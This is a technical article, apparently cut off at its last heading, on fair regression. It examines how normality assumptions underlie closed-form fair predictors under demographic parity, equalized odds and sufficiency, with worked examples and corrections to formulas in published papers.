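# Gaussian assumptions in fair regression, and how far their conclusions hold on non-Gaussian data

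## Fair regression and what a normal distribution simplifies

Fair regression is the problem of predicting a number about a person, such as a salary, a credit risk or a first-year college grade, while limiting how the prediction depends on a protected attribute such as race or sex. It developed alongside work on fair classification, where the output is a yes or a no. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, give a practical reason for treating numbers separately: professional decision makers often resist a tool that outputs the decision itself, because it limits their autonomy, and more readily accept one that outputs a score.

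Numerical predictions have a whole distribution per group, which is harder to estimate and constrain than the single rate per group that yes/no predictions give. Much of the theory simplifies the problem by assuming that something in the data follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell-shaped curve that a mean and a standard deviation describe completely. Optimal fair predictors then become short formulas. Salaries, insurance claims and crime rates are not bell-shaped, so anyone who uses these formulas needs to know how much each one depends on normality. "Gaussian" also refers to at least four different assumptions in this literature, and a dataset can badly violate one while coming close to satisfying another.

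### The prediction problem

*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) uses salary prediction as its example. Let $X$ be a candidate's skills, $A$ the protected attribute and $Y$ the candidate's current market salary. Past discrimination may have left salaries unbalanced between groups. A predictor $f$ turns $X$ and $A$ into a score $R = f(X,A)$, here a recommended salary. The usual measure of its error is the squared loss $E[(Y-R)^2]$.

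With no fairness constraint, the best score is the conditional mean $\eta(X,A) = E[Y \mid X,A]$, the average salary among people with the same skills and the same attribute. For any other score the error splits in two:

$$E[(Y-R)^2] = E[(Y-\eta)^2] + E[(\eta-R)^2].$$

No predictor can reduce the first term. Fair regression under squared loss therefore means finding the score closest to $\eta$ among those that meet a fairness criterion. The remaining distance measures how much error the criterion adds.

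Leaving $A$ out of the inputs does not by itself make a score fair. If skills had the same distribution in every group, any function of them would too, but *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) calls that case clearly unrealistic. Some laws still forbid using $A$ directly, and the best score without a fairness constraint is then $E[Y \mid X]$. Divol and Gaucher prove, for two groups, that the optimal fair score under such a ban depends on an estimate of $A$ from the features, so it still uses the attribute indirectly. Most of the formulas below let the score use $A$.

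### Three criteria

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, set out the three standard criteria as statements about independence:

- Demographic parity: $R$ is independent of $A$. Recommended salaries have the same distribution in every group.
- Equalized odds, or separation: $R$ is independent of $A$ given $Y$. Among people who earn the same, recommendations do not vary with group.
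- Sufficiency: $Y$ is independent of $A$ given $R$. Among people with the same recommendation, actual salaries do not vary with group.

Equalized odds conditions on the recorded outcome $Y$. *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) points out that this makes sense only if the recorded $Y$ is unbiased, which is doubtful for market salaries.

Demographic parity also has a weak form, which requires only that the average score be the same in every group. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue that the weak form is sometimes the right target, such as when the concern is a systematic shift in average recommendations. The strong form, full independence, also constrains the spread, tails and shape of the scores, which they argue can needlessly reduce accuracy in that case. They measure violations by the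 variance of $E[R \mid A]$ across values of $A$, which is zero exactly when the averages agree. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, make the same distinction between weak and strong parity and base their unfairness measure on the strong form.

### Measuring the gap between groups

The simplest measure of dependence is the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A) = E[(R-E[R])(A-E[A])]$. For a yes/no attribute coded 0 or 1, with a share $p$ of ones, it equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the two groups' average scores, so zero covariance is equivalent to weak parity. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, treat the two as equivalent for attributes in general, but this is not always true. For example, if $A$ is standard normal and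 $R = A^2$, the covariance is $E[A^3] = 0$, yet the score rises as $A$ moves away from zero, so weak parity fails.

To compare whole distributions, start from the cumulative distribution function $F_a(t)$, the share of group $a$ with scores at or below $t$. Its inverse is the quantile function $Q_a(u)$, the score below which a fraction $u$ of the group falls; $Q_a(0.9)$ is the recommended salary that 90% of group $a$ do not exceed. Two distances follow:

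$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_t |F_0(t)-F_1(t)|, \qquad W_2 = \left(\int_0^1 (Q_0(u)-Q_1(u))^2\,du\right)^{1/2}.$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative curves and runs from 0 to 1. Agarwal and colleagues and *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (2021) use a similar measure that compares each group with the whole population. With two groups, a group's gap from the population is the KS distance multiplied by the other group's share, so readers need to check which version a published figure uses.

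The Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$ between two distributions is the root mean squared gap between their matching quantiles, in the units of the score. It matters for the theory because the distribution of the best score under demographic parity is the barycentre of the groups' distributions, a kind of average defined by this distance.

KS and $W_2$ can differ sharply. Suppose two groups have identical scores, except that the top 1% of one group each score a million higher. The KS distance is at most 0.01, which most auditors would accept, but $W_2$ is 100,000.

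### Three facts about normal variables

Several variables are jointly normal if every weighted sum of them is normal. An equivalent definition builds them all as linear functions of independent standard normal variables. The lecture notes in MIT's *Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2018) prove the three facts on which the fairness formulas draw:

1. If two jointly normal variables have zero covariance, they are independent.
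2. If $U$ and $V$ are jointly normal, the mean of $U$ given $V=v$ is a straight line in $v$, namely $\mu_U + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U,V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)}(v-\mu_V)$, and the variance of $U$ around that line is the same at every $v$.
3. Weighted sums of jointly normal variables are themselves normal.

Weighted sums of jointly normal variables stay normal because a linear function of a linear function is linear. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent because means and covariances determine the entire joint distribution, and independent normal variables with the same means and variances would have the same covariance matrix. The mean of $U$ given $V$ is a straight line in $V$ because the residual, $U$ minus its linear prediction from $V$, has zero covariance with $V$ and is jointly normal with it, and is therefore independent of it. Learning $V$ therefore changes only the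 centre of $U$'s distribution.

Demographic parity for a numerical score is an infinite set of constraints, one for each threshold $t$, but under joint normality a single covariance equation replaces them all. The straight-line conditional mean makes $\eta$ linear, so when there is no fairness constraint, a search restricted to linear predictors still finds the best predictor. Because a linear score is normal, its mean and standard deviation determine its whole distribution.

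None of this holds in general. Suppose recommended salaries are normally distributed within each of two groups, with a mean of 50,000 in both but a standard deviation of 5,000 in one and 15,000 in the other. The covariance between score and group is zero, yet about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second get a recommendation above 60,000. The KS distance between the two distributions is 0.24, and their $W_2$ distance is 10,000. Steinberg and colleagues warn that criteria based on averages miss this kind of harm. In one of their simulations, the scores of two groups differed only in variance, and their dependence measure, which runs from 0 (fair) to 1, was 0.08 for demographic parity and 0.32 for equalized odds.

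Two uncorrelated variables can be dependent even if each is normal by itself. Rosenthal (2005), in *A Rant About Uncorrelated Normal Random Variables*, takes a standard normal $X$ and flips its sign on the toss of a fair coin to get $Y$. Both are standard normal and their covariance is zero, but they are dependent because $|X| = |Y|$ always. Their sum equals zero half the time, so it isn't normal, which means $X$ and $Y$ are not jointly normal.

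Average salary no longer follows a straight line when salaries are skewed. If the logarithm of salary is normal with mean $a+bv$ and variance $s^2$ for people with $v$ years of experience, their average salary is $\exp(a+bv+s^2/2)$, which is a curve in $v$. The standard deviation of salary grows in proportion to that average.

Joint normality even tidies up the relations between the criteria. For jointly normal variables, the covariance of score and attribute given the outcome is

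$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,A \mid Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(R,A) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Demographic parity makes the first term on the right zero, and equalized odds makes the whole expression zero. If both hold, the product in the numerator must be zero, so either the score is useless for predicting the outcome or the outcome doesn't depend on the attribute. del Barrio and colleagues state this incompatibility for outcomes of any kind, but it needs an extra condition when outcomes are numerical. For example, let $U$ and $V$ be independent coin flips worth 0 or 1, with $U$ as the score, $V$ as the attribute and $Y = 2U+V$ as the outcome. The score and attribute are independent, and they remain independent given $Y$ because $Y$ determines them both. Demographic parity and equalized odds therefore both hold, even though $Y$ depends on the score and on the attribute.

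### Four assumptions under one name

| Assumption | What it requires | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Joint normality | $(X,A,Y)$ together follow one multivariate normal distribution | Continuous |
| Group-wise normal features | $X$ is normal within each group, with the group's own mean and covariance | Group label |
| Normal noise only | The part of $Y$ (or of $X$) that a linear model leaves unexplained is normal | Either |
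| Normal scores only | $R$ is normal within each group | Group label |

Joint normality is the strongest of these assumptions, and all three facts apply directly. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) use it to show that the best equalized-odds predictor under squared loss is linear. They also show that, for linear scores, equalized odds is equivalent to a single covariance condition, which they call equalized correlations. They stress that this equivalence generally fails for non-Gaussian data.

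Tierny and colleagues model salary as a linear function of features and group plus standard normal noise. The features are normal within each group, and each group has its own feature means and covariance matrix. Any linear score is therefore normal within each group, and its distribution across the whole population is a mixture of normals. Differences in feature means shift a group's average score, and differences in covariance matrices change its spread. An earlier model by Fukuchi and Sakuma, as Tierny and colleagues summarise it, gives every feature the same variance in every group and allows no correlation between features.

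An assumption about noise alone restricts the data much less. In a model that Tierny and colleagues attribute to Chzhen and Schreuder, each group has its own intercept and the outcome noise is normal. The features can follow any distribution, provided it is the same in every group. Tang and Zhang also place their conditions on noise terms, but one of those terms is part of the features. They write $X = qA + E_X$, where $E_X$ is the part of $X$ that the attribute does not explain. If $A$ is a group label and $E_X$ is normal, the features are normal within each group with a common variance, so this noise assumption is close to the group-wise one.

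Assuming that the scores are normal places no direct condition on the features or the outcome. A score that adds up many features can look bell-shaped even when no single feature does. For demographic parity, normality of the scores is often the assumption that matters, because the optimal correction depends only on the groups' distributions of $\eta$. Normality of $\eta$ simplifies the formula, but the optimum exists without it. The general theorem that Divol and Gaucher quote, for scores that may use $A$, requires only that the distribution of $\eta$ in each group have no atoms, meaning no single value that a positive fraction of the group shares.

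Every component of a jointly normal vector must itself be normal. A yes/no protected attribute takes only two values, so data that include one cannot be jointly normal, however salaries and skills are distributed. The same is true of race recorded in five categories. Theorems that assume joint normality therefore do not strictly apply to most fairness datasets.

The review by del Barrio and colleagues shows how easy this is to overlook. It notes that most fairness theory concerns a binary attribute. Yet its section on equalized odds in regression starts from a linear model with normal errors, then assumes that the features, attribute and outcome are jointly normal, which normal errors alone do not imply. The simulation that follows draws the protected attribute from a normal distribution, which satisfies the theorem's assumption but does not resemble sex or race.

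Some protected attributes are continuous. Tang and Zhang mention an ethnic group's share of a city district's population, and Petrulionyte and colleagues use a ten-dimensional demographic attribute from a dataset on crime in American communities. But a share lies between 0 and 1, so a normal distribution can only approximate it, and probably does so poorly when most districts have a share close to zero.

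### Why real outcomes are not normal

A normal variable has no upper or lower limit, but grade averages stop at the top of the scale and salaries cannot fall below zero. Agarwal and colleagues build in such limits by assuming that outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1. A few very large salaries also pull the mean above the median, and people report salaries in round figures. Insurance claims and medical costs have heavy tails. A normal variable lands more than five standard deviations above its mean about once in 3.5 million draws, while a claims file of a few thousand rows may well contain several such values. Claims also have a spike at zero, because most policyholders claim nothing in a typical year.

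How much a non-Gaussian outcome matters depends on the fairness criterion. Equalized odds conditions on $Y$, so a spike or long tail in the outcome directly affects the fairness constraint. Demographic parity does not condition on $Y$, and its no-atoms requirement applies to the scores $\eta(X,A)$, so many zeros in the outcome need not create an atom in the scores. For example, expected claims can vary smoothly across drivers even if nine in ten claim nothing.

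## Exact solutions when features, attribute and outcome are jointly normal

Under joint normality, fair regression can be solved by hand because each of the three criteria reduces to one equation in variances and covariances. For demographic parity and equalized odds, the best score that satisfies the equation is a weighted sum of the features and the attribute, and a short formula gives the weights. Here $A$ is a single continuous attribute, such as age in the salary example, and every variable is measured from its mean, so scores have no intercept.

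### Three criteria as three equations

A linear score $R = w_X^\top X + w_A A$ is jointly normal with $A$ and $Y$. The formula given earlier for the covariance of score and attribute given the outcome has the same form for any three jointly normal variables:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U,V \mid W) = \mathrm{Cov}(U,V) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U,W)\,\mathrm{Cov}(W,V)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}.$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of what remains of $U$ and $V$ after subtracting their linear predictions from $W$. These remainders are independent of $W$, so if their covariance is zero, $U$ and $V$ are independent given $W$. Substituting the score, attribute and outcome gives:

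- Demographic parity: $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A) = 0$.
- Equalized odds: $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)$.
- Sufficiency: $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)\,\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,R)\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,A)$.

The equalized-odds equation is the condition that Woodworth and colleagues call equalized correlations.

Darlington wrote down these equations in 1971 while comparing definitions of a fair educational or employment test, according to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018). With $\rho$ for correlation, demographic parity is $\rho_{RA} = 0$, equalized odds is $\rho_{RA} = \rho_{RY}\,\rho_{AY}$, and sufficiency is $\rho_{RA} = \rho_{AY}/\rho_{RY}$. Darlington used the last equation to express T. Anne Cleary's criterion, under which a test is unbiased if a single regression line predicts the outcome without consistent error in any group.

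As the score becomes less accurate and $\rho_{RY}$ falls, equalized odds requires the score to be less correlated with the attribute, while sufficiency requires it to be more correlated. Once $\rho_{RY}$ drops below $\rho_{AY}$, no score can satisfy sufficiency, because the required correlation would exceed 1. The two criteria agree only when the score predicts the outcome perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with the attribute.

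Hutchinson and Mitchell add in a footnote that they believe Darlington's versions of these criteria hold only under multivariate normality. For Cleary's criterion, one direction does not need normality. If a single straight line $E[Y \mid R,A] = bR$ fits everyone, then $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,A)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,R) = b\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$, and the sufficiency equation follows whatever the distribution. Normality allows the reverse step, from the equation to full conditional independence. Hutchinson and Mitchell also report that only the equalized-odds version makes the errors in estimating $Y$ from $R$ uncorrelated with the attribute. By the algebra, the sufficiency version has that property, while under equalized odds the uncorrelated errors are those in estimating $R$ from $Y$.

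### Least squares with one constraint

Stack the features and the attribute into one vector $Z = (X,A)$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $c = \mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)$ and $a = \mathrm{Cov}(Z,A)$, so that $\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y) = w^\top c$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A) = w^\top a$. The squared error of a linear score is

$$E[(Y-R)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2w^\top c + w^\top \Sigma w,$$

and with no constraint the minimum is at $\hat w = \Sigma^{-1}c$. Call the resulting score $\hat R$.

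Demographic parity and equalized odds are both linear constraints, $w^\top v = 0$. For demographic parity $v = a$. For equalized odds $v = a - \kappa c$, where $\kappa = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the slope of the attribute on the outcome, and $w^\top v$ is then exactly the covariance of score and attribute given the outcome. Adding $2\alpha\, w^\top v$ to the error, with $\alpha$ as the multiplier, and setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma w = c - \alpha v$. Hence

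$$w^* = \hat w - \alpha\,\Sigma^{-1}v, \qquad \alpha = \frac{v^\top \hat w}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v} = \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

The constraint raises the squared error by $(v^\top\hat w)^2 / (v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v)$. The numerator is the square of the unconstrained score's violation of the criterion, so correcting a nearly fair score adds very little error. With several continuous attributes, each has its own constraint, and $\alpha$ becomes a vector. Woodworth and colleagues give their proof in this more general form.

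For demographic parity the formula collapses further. The vector $a$ is the column of $\Sigma$ that belongs to $A$, so $\Sigma^{-1}a$ is zero except for a one in the attribute's position, and

$$R_{DP} = \hat R - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}\,A.$$

The fair score differs from the unconstrained score only in its weight on the attribute. If the outcome is salary and the attribute is age, the fair recommendation is the ordinary prediction minus the salary one would predict from age alone. The added error is $\rho_{AY}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the part of the outcome's variance that the attribute explains by itself.

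Regressing each feature on the attribute and predicting the outcome from the residuals gives the same score. Lin and Booth (2026) use this method in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* for unrecorded group labels, which they first estimate from the features. Their features are normal within each group, so the data are not jointly normal and demographic parity has to be shown separately. The accuracy calculation still applies because it depends only on variances and covariances.

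In Lin and Booth's simplest case, a single feature has mean $\mu$ in one group, which contains a share $p$ of people, and mean 0 in the other. The feature has variance $\sigma_e^2$ in both groups and slope $\beta$ on the outcome. Predicting from the feature explains a share $\beta^2(p(1-p)\mu^2 + \sigma_e^2)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ of the outcome's variance, and predicting from the residual explains $\beta^2\sigma_e^2/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The difference is $\beta^2p(1-p)\mu^2/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which equals $\rho_{AY}^2$, as the general formula requires. Lin and Booth say that the residual carries little information about the outcome when the groups are far apart. The residual explains the same absolute amount, $\beta^2\sigma_e^2$, however large $\mu$ is, but its share falls because the total variance grows. They derive these expressions for the true group labels and leave the extra error from estimating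 the labels to future work.

Equalized odds is cheaper. Let $q$ be the share of the outcome's variance that $\hat R$ explains. Substituting $v = a - \kappa c$ gives an added error of

$$\frac{\rho_{AY}^2\,(1-q)^2}{1 - 2\rho_{AY}^2 + q\,\rho_{AY}^2}\;\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Since $\hat R$ can use the attribute, $q$ is at least $\rho_{AY}^2$, so equalized odds never adds more error than demographic parity does. The two add the same error when the features add nothing to what the attribute predicts. As the features improve and $q$ approaches 1, the error added by equalized odds goes to zero, because a perfect prediction satisfies equalized odds. The error added by demographic parity does not depend on the quality of the features.

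Sufficiency does not fit this scheme, because $\mathrm{Var}(R) = w^\top\Sigma w$ makes its equation quadratic in the weights. But the least-squares predictor $\hat R$ already satisfies that equation. Its residual $Y - \hat R$ is uncorrelated with every linear function of $X$ and $A$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A) = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat R,A)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat R) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat R)$. Under joint normality the residual is also independent of $\hat R$ and $A$, so $\hat R$ satisfies full sufficiency with no loss of accuracy.

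Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove a version of this without normality in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Under what they call reasonable conditions, a score's excess error over the best possible score bounds its departure from sufficiency. They also prove that as this excess error shrinks, the score violates demographic parity and equalized odds more. In the normal model, the unconstrained optimum violates equalized odds by $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)(1-q)$, so better features shrink that violation, but better training on the same features does not.

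### One example, three scores

Suppose skill $X$, age $A$ and salary $Y$ are jointly normal, each with variance 1. The correlation of skill with salary is 0.6, of age with salary 0.5, and of skill with age 0.4. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}0.4\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unconstrained weights are $\Sigma^{-1}c = (0.476,\ 0.310)$. For equalized odds, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $v = (0.4,\,1) - 0.5\,(0.6,\,0.5) = (0.1,\ 0.75)$, so the constraint is $0.1\,w_X + 0.75\,w_A = 0$ and the score must be proportional to $X - 0.133A$. Demographic parity requires $0.4\,w_X + w_A = 0$, so the score must be proportional to $X - 0.4A$. In both cases, least squares determines the scale.

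| Criterion | Best score | Mean squared error | Correlation with $A$ | Correlation with $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sufficiency holds) | $0.476X + 0.310A$ | 0.560 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Equalized odds | $0.585X - 0.078A$ | 0.688 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Demographic parity | $0.476X - 0.190A$ | 0.810 | 0 | 0.44 |

Recommending the average salary to everyone would give an error of 1, so the three scores explain 44%, 31% and 19% of the variation in salary. Demographic parity adds 0.25 ($0.5^2$) to the error, and equalized odds adds 0.128.

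Although older candidates with the same skill earn more in this model, age gets a negative weight under equalized odds because skill is more strongly related to age than salary alone would explain. If the correlation between skill and age were $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, skill alone would satisfy equalized odds and age would get no weight. The correlation is 0.4, so the score subtracts a small multiple of age to compensate. If it were below 0.3, the weight on age would be positive.

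Sufficiency is a weak requirement in this example. Its quadratic equation has two solutions up to scale, the unconstrained score and age itself. A score that ranks candidates only by age satisfies sufficiency trivially, because people with the same score are the same age.

Darlington's comparison also included Thorndike's criterion, $\rho_{RA} = \rho_{AY}$, which lies between equalized odds and sufficiency. The best score that satisfies it has an error of 0.606.

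Tolerating a little unfairness recovers a substantial amount of accuracy. Lin and Booth limit the share of the score's variance that the attribute explains to some $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = 0$ is the demographic-parity solution. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lowers the error from 0.810 to 0.766, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.673, which is below the error under exact equalized odds. The error falls steeply at first because the score's correlation with the attribute grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so a tolerance of 1% permits a correlation of 0.1.

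### Why no nonlinear score does better

The calculation so far has covered only linear scores. Under joint normality, the best linear score that satisfies equalized odds is also the best among all scores that satisfy it, by the fourth theorem of Woodworth and colleagues. The proof relaxes the problem, solves the relaxed version and shows that the solution satisfies the original constraint.

Let $R$ be any score that satisfies equalized odds, possibly nonlinear or partly random. Since $R$ and $A$ are independent given $Y$, their covariance equals the covariance of their conditional means, $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A) = \mathrm{Cov}(E[R \mid Y],\,E[A \mid Y])$. Joint normality makes $E[A \mid Y] = \kappa Y$, so the right-hand side becomes $\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)$, and $R$ satisfies equalized correlations. Every equalized-odds score is therefore allowed in the relaxed problem, so the relaxed optimum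 is at least as accurate as any of them.

Now minimise the error over all scores that satisfy equalized correlations. The constraint is $E[R(A - \kappa Y)] = 0$, and averaging over $Y$ for people with the same $X$ and $A$ turns it into $E[R(A - \kappa\eta)] = 0$, where $\eta = E[Y \mid X,A]$. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the problem separates into one small problem for each combination of $X$ and $A$, which is to choose the number $r$ that minimises

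$$r^2 - 2\eta r + 2\lambda(A - \kappa\eta)\,r.$$

The solution to the relaxed problem is $r = \eta - \lambda(A - \kappa\eta)$. Under joint normality, $\eta$ is linear in $X$ and $A$, so $r$ is too. For linear scores, equalized correlations and equalized odds are equivalent, so $r$ satisfies equalized odds. No other equalized-odds score can do better than $r$, because the relaxed problem allows all of them.

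The same argument is shorter for demographic parity, because independence implies zero covariance for any distribution. The relaxed optimum is $\eta - \lambda A$, which is linear under joint normality, so its zero covariance with $A$ makes it independent of $A$. The errors of 0.688 and 0.810 are therefore the lowest that any score, including a neural network's output, can achieve on normal data with those correlations.

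Woodworth and colleagues say that equalized odds "generally implies" equalized correlations. The argument above relied on the mean of $A$ given $Y$ being linear in $Y$, and without this the implication can fail. Let $Y$ be standard normal, let the attribute $A$ be $Y^2$ plus noise, and let the score $R$ be $Y^2$ plus independent noise. Score and attribute are independent given $Y$, so equalized odds holds. But $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A) = 2$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y) = 0$, so equalized correlations fails. This cannot happen with a binary outcome, because any function of a variable with two values is linear on those values.

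The relaxation to equalized correlations matters because the exact problem is hard without normality. A numerical score satisfies equalized odds for a yes/no outcome only if the groups' true and false positive rates match at every threshold, and Woodworth and colleagues note that a useful linear score with this property exists only for rather special distributions. They also prove that no efficient general algorithm can match the rates even at one threshold, assuming that a standard problem about random logical formulas is hard. Equalized correlations is a single linear equation, which can be imposed when minimizing any convex loss.

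Even under joint normality, a predictor is unlikely to satisfy equalized odds by accident. Tang and Zhang find that, with one feature and normal noise, equalized odds requires an exact ratio between the weights on the feature and the attribute, which is $-0.133$ in the example. With non-normal noise, even that ratio generally fails to satisfy equalized odds.

### Correcting a score that already exists

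The fifth theorem of Woodworth and colleagues shows that the corrected score can be computed from the unconstrained one without going back to the features:

$$R^* = \hat R - \alpha\,(A - \kappa\hat R), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A) - \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(A) - 2\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A) + \kappa^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R,Y)}.$$

This has the same form as the optimum in the proof above, with the linear score $\hat R$ in place of $\eta$. The term in brackets is the attribute minus the value one would predict for it if the score were the true outcome. An organisation can compute $R^*$ from each person's score, attribute and outcome alone. In the example, $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R,Y) = 0.440$, so $\alpha = 0.280/0.610 = 0.459$ and $R^* = 1.229\hat R - 0.459A$. Multiplying out gives $0.585X - 0.078A$ again.

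Correcting a finished predictor can give a less accurate result than imposing the fairness constraint from the start. Woodworth and colleagues construct a yes/no problem in which the feature agrees with the outcome with probability $1-2\epsilon$ and the attribute agrees with probability $1-\epsilon$. A classifier trained for accuracy uses only the attribute. Any correction of that classifier that satisfies equalized odds must ignore its output, which leaves an error rate of one half, although the feature alone would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of $2\epsilon$. For linear scores under squared loss and equalized correlations, however, fitting first and correcting afterwards gives the same score as imposing the constraint from the start.

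This result follows from the algebra of variances and covariances and doesn't require normality, so it holds for salaries, claims or crime rates as long as the variances are finite. Woodworth and colleagues state it for a yes/no outcome coded $\pm1$, which cannot be normal. However, the result guarantees only equalized correlations, and the score it gives is the best only among linear scores.

Equalized correlations does not control the spread of the scores, as in the earlier example of two groups with the same average recommendation. Suppose that among people who earn the same amount, recommendations are correct on average in both groups but are typically off by 5,000 in one and 10,000 in the other. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y)$, so equalized correlations holds exactly while equalized odds fails.

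The formula also assumes that $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R,A) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)$, which holds when $\hat R$ is a least-squares fit that had access to the attribute. Many deployed scores leave the attribute out and may not satisfy this condition. In the example, the best score from skill alone is $0.6X$. Applying the formula to it gives $0.763X - 0.542A$ and changes the covariance with age given salary from 0.06 to $-0.33$, so the correction makes the unfairness worse and reverses its direction. The remedy is to regress the outcome on the existing score and the attribute first, and then apply the formula to the result.

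### Two errors in the published formulas

Anyone who implements these solutions from the papers should check them against the constraint, because the main text of Woodworth and colleagues misprints the multiplier for the weights as $\alpha = v^\top\Sigma c/(v^\top\Sigma v)$. Both occurrences of $\Sigma$ should be $\Sigma^{-1}$, as in the derivation above and the paper's own appendix. In the example, the misprinted formula gives $\alpha = 1.004$ instead of 0.459, and the resulting score is $0.715X - 0.539A$. Its covariance with age given salary is $-0.333$, a larger violation than the unconstrained score's 0.280, and its mean squared error is 1.17, worse than recommending the same salary to everyone. The formula for correcting an existing score is printed correctly.

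del Barrio and colleagues solve the same problem by substitution. Their Proposition 3.5 starts from the equalized-odds constraint on a score $\beta_0A + \beta^\top X$,

$$\beta^\top\big(\Sigma_{XA}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)\,\Sigma_{XY}\big) + \beta_0\big(\mathrm{Var}(A)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)^2\big) = 0,$$

where $\Sigma_{XA}$ and $\Sigma_{XY}$ are the covariances of the features with the attribute and the outcome. They define $C$ as the first bracket divided by the second, which is possible when $Y$ and $A$ are not perfectly correlated. The constraint then says $\beta_0 = -\beta^\top C$. The proposition prints $\beta_0 = \beta^\top C$, and the proof carries the wrong sign through to the end.

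With the sign restored, the score is $\beta^\top(X - CA)$, so the problem is an ordinary regression of $Y$ on the adjusted features $\tilde X = X - CA$:

$$\beta = \Sigma_{\tilde X}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\tilde XY}, \qquad \Sigma_{\tilde XY} = \Sigma_{XY} - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)\,C,$$

$$\Sigma_{\tilde X} = \Sigma_X + \mathrm{Var}(A)\,CC^\top - C\,\Sigma_{XA}^\top - \Sigma_{XA}\,C^\top.$$

In the example, $C = 0.1/0.75 = 0.133$, and the corrected formula reproduces the score proportional to $X - 0.133A$. The printed formula gives $0.593X + 0.079A$, with a mean squared error of 0.605 and a covariance with age given salary of 0.119. This mistake is harder to notice than the missing inverse because it makes the result look better. Equalized odds appears to add 0.045 to the error when it actually adds 0.128, and the printed formula's error is lower because its score doesn't meet the constraint.

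del Barrio and colleagues follow the proposition with a simulation of the cost of equalized odds. They draw the attribute from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10, and two independent normal features with variances 2 and 3, each with a covariance of 0.1 with the attribute. For sample sizes from 100 to 10,000 they repeat the experiment 1,000 times and plot the average and the standard deviation of the added error, which appears to settle down as the sample grows.

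The simulation supports little more than the claim that the cost can be estimated from normal data. All its variables are normal, so it doesn't show what happens with skewed or heavy-tailed outcomes. Its covariances of 0.1 correspond to correlations of about 0.02, so the features hardly act as proxies for the attribute, which are the reason fair regression is difficult. Convergence also doesn't show that the formula is correct, because an estimate computed with the wrong sign would still converge to a wrong value.

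### Where normality enters

Most of the algebra in this solution holds without normality. The table separates the steps that require normality from those that use only variances and covariances.

| Step | Fact about normal variables | Without joint normality |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity implies $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A)=0$ | None | Always true |
| Equalized odds implies equalized correlations | The average of $A$ given $Y$ is a straight line | True for yes/no outcomes, can fail for numerical ones |
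| For a linear score, the covariance equation implies the full criterion | Weighted sums stay normal, and zero covariance means independence | Generally false |
| The best fair score is linear | The average of $Y$ given $X$ and $A$ is a straight line, plus the previous step | Nonlinear scores may do better |
| The unconstrained optimum satisfies sufficiency | The residual is independent of the score and the attribute | For $\eta$, average outcomes agree at each score, but their spread may differ |
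| Formulas for the weights, the multiplier and the added error | None | True for the best linear score under the covariance constraint |
| Correcting $\hat R$ without access to the features | None | True, with equalized correlations as the only guarantee |

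## Exact demographic parity when scores are normal within each group

The covariance formulas for demographic parity require a continuous attribute that is jointly normal with the features and the outcome. For group labels such as sex or race, the exact solution depends on how the unconstrained score $\eta$ is distributed within each group. When those distributions are normal, the solution only shifts and rescales each group's scores.

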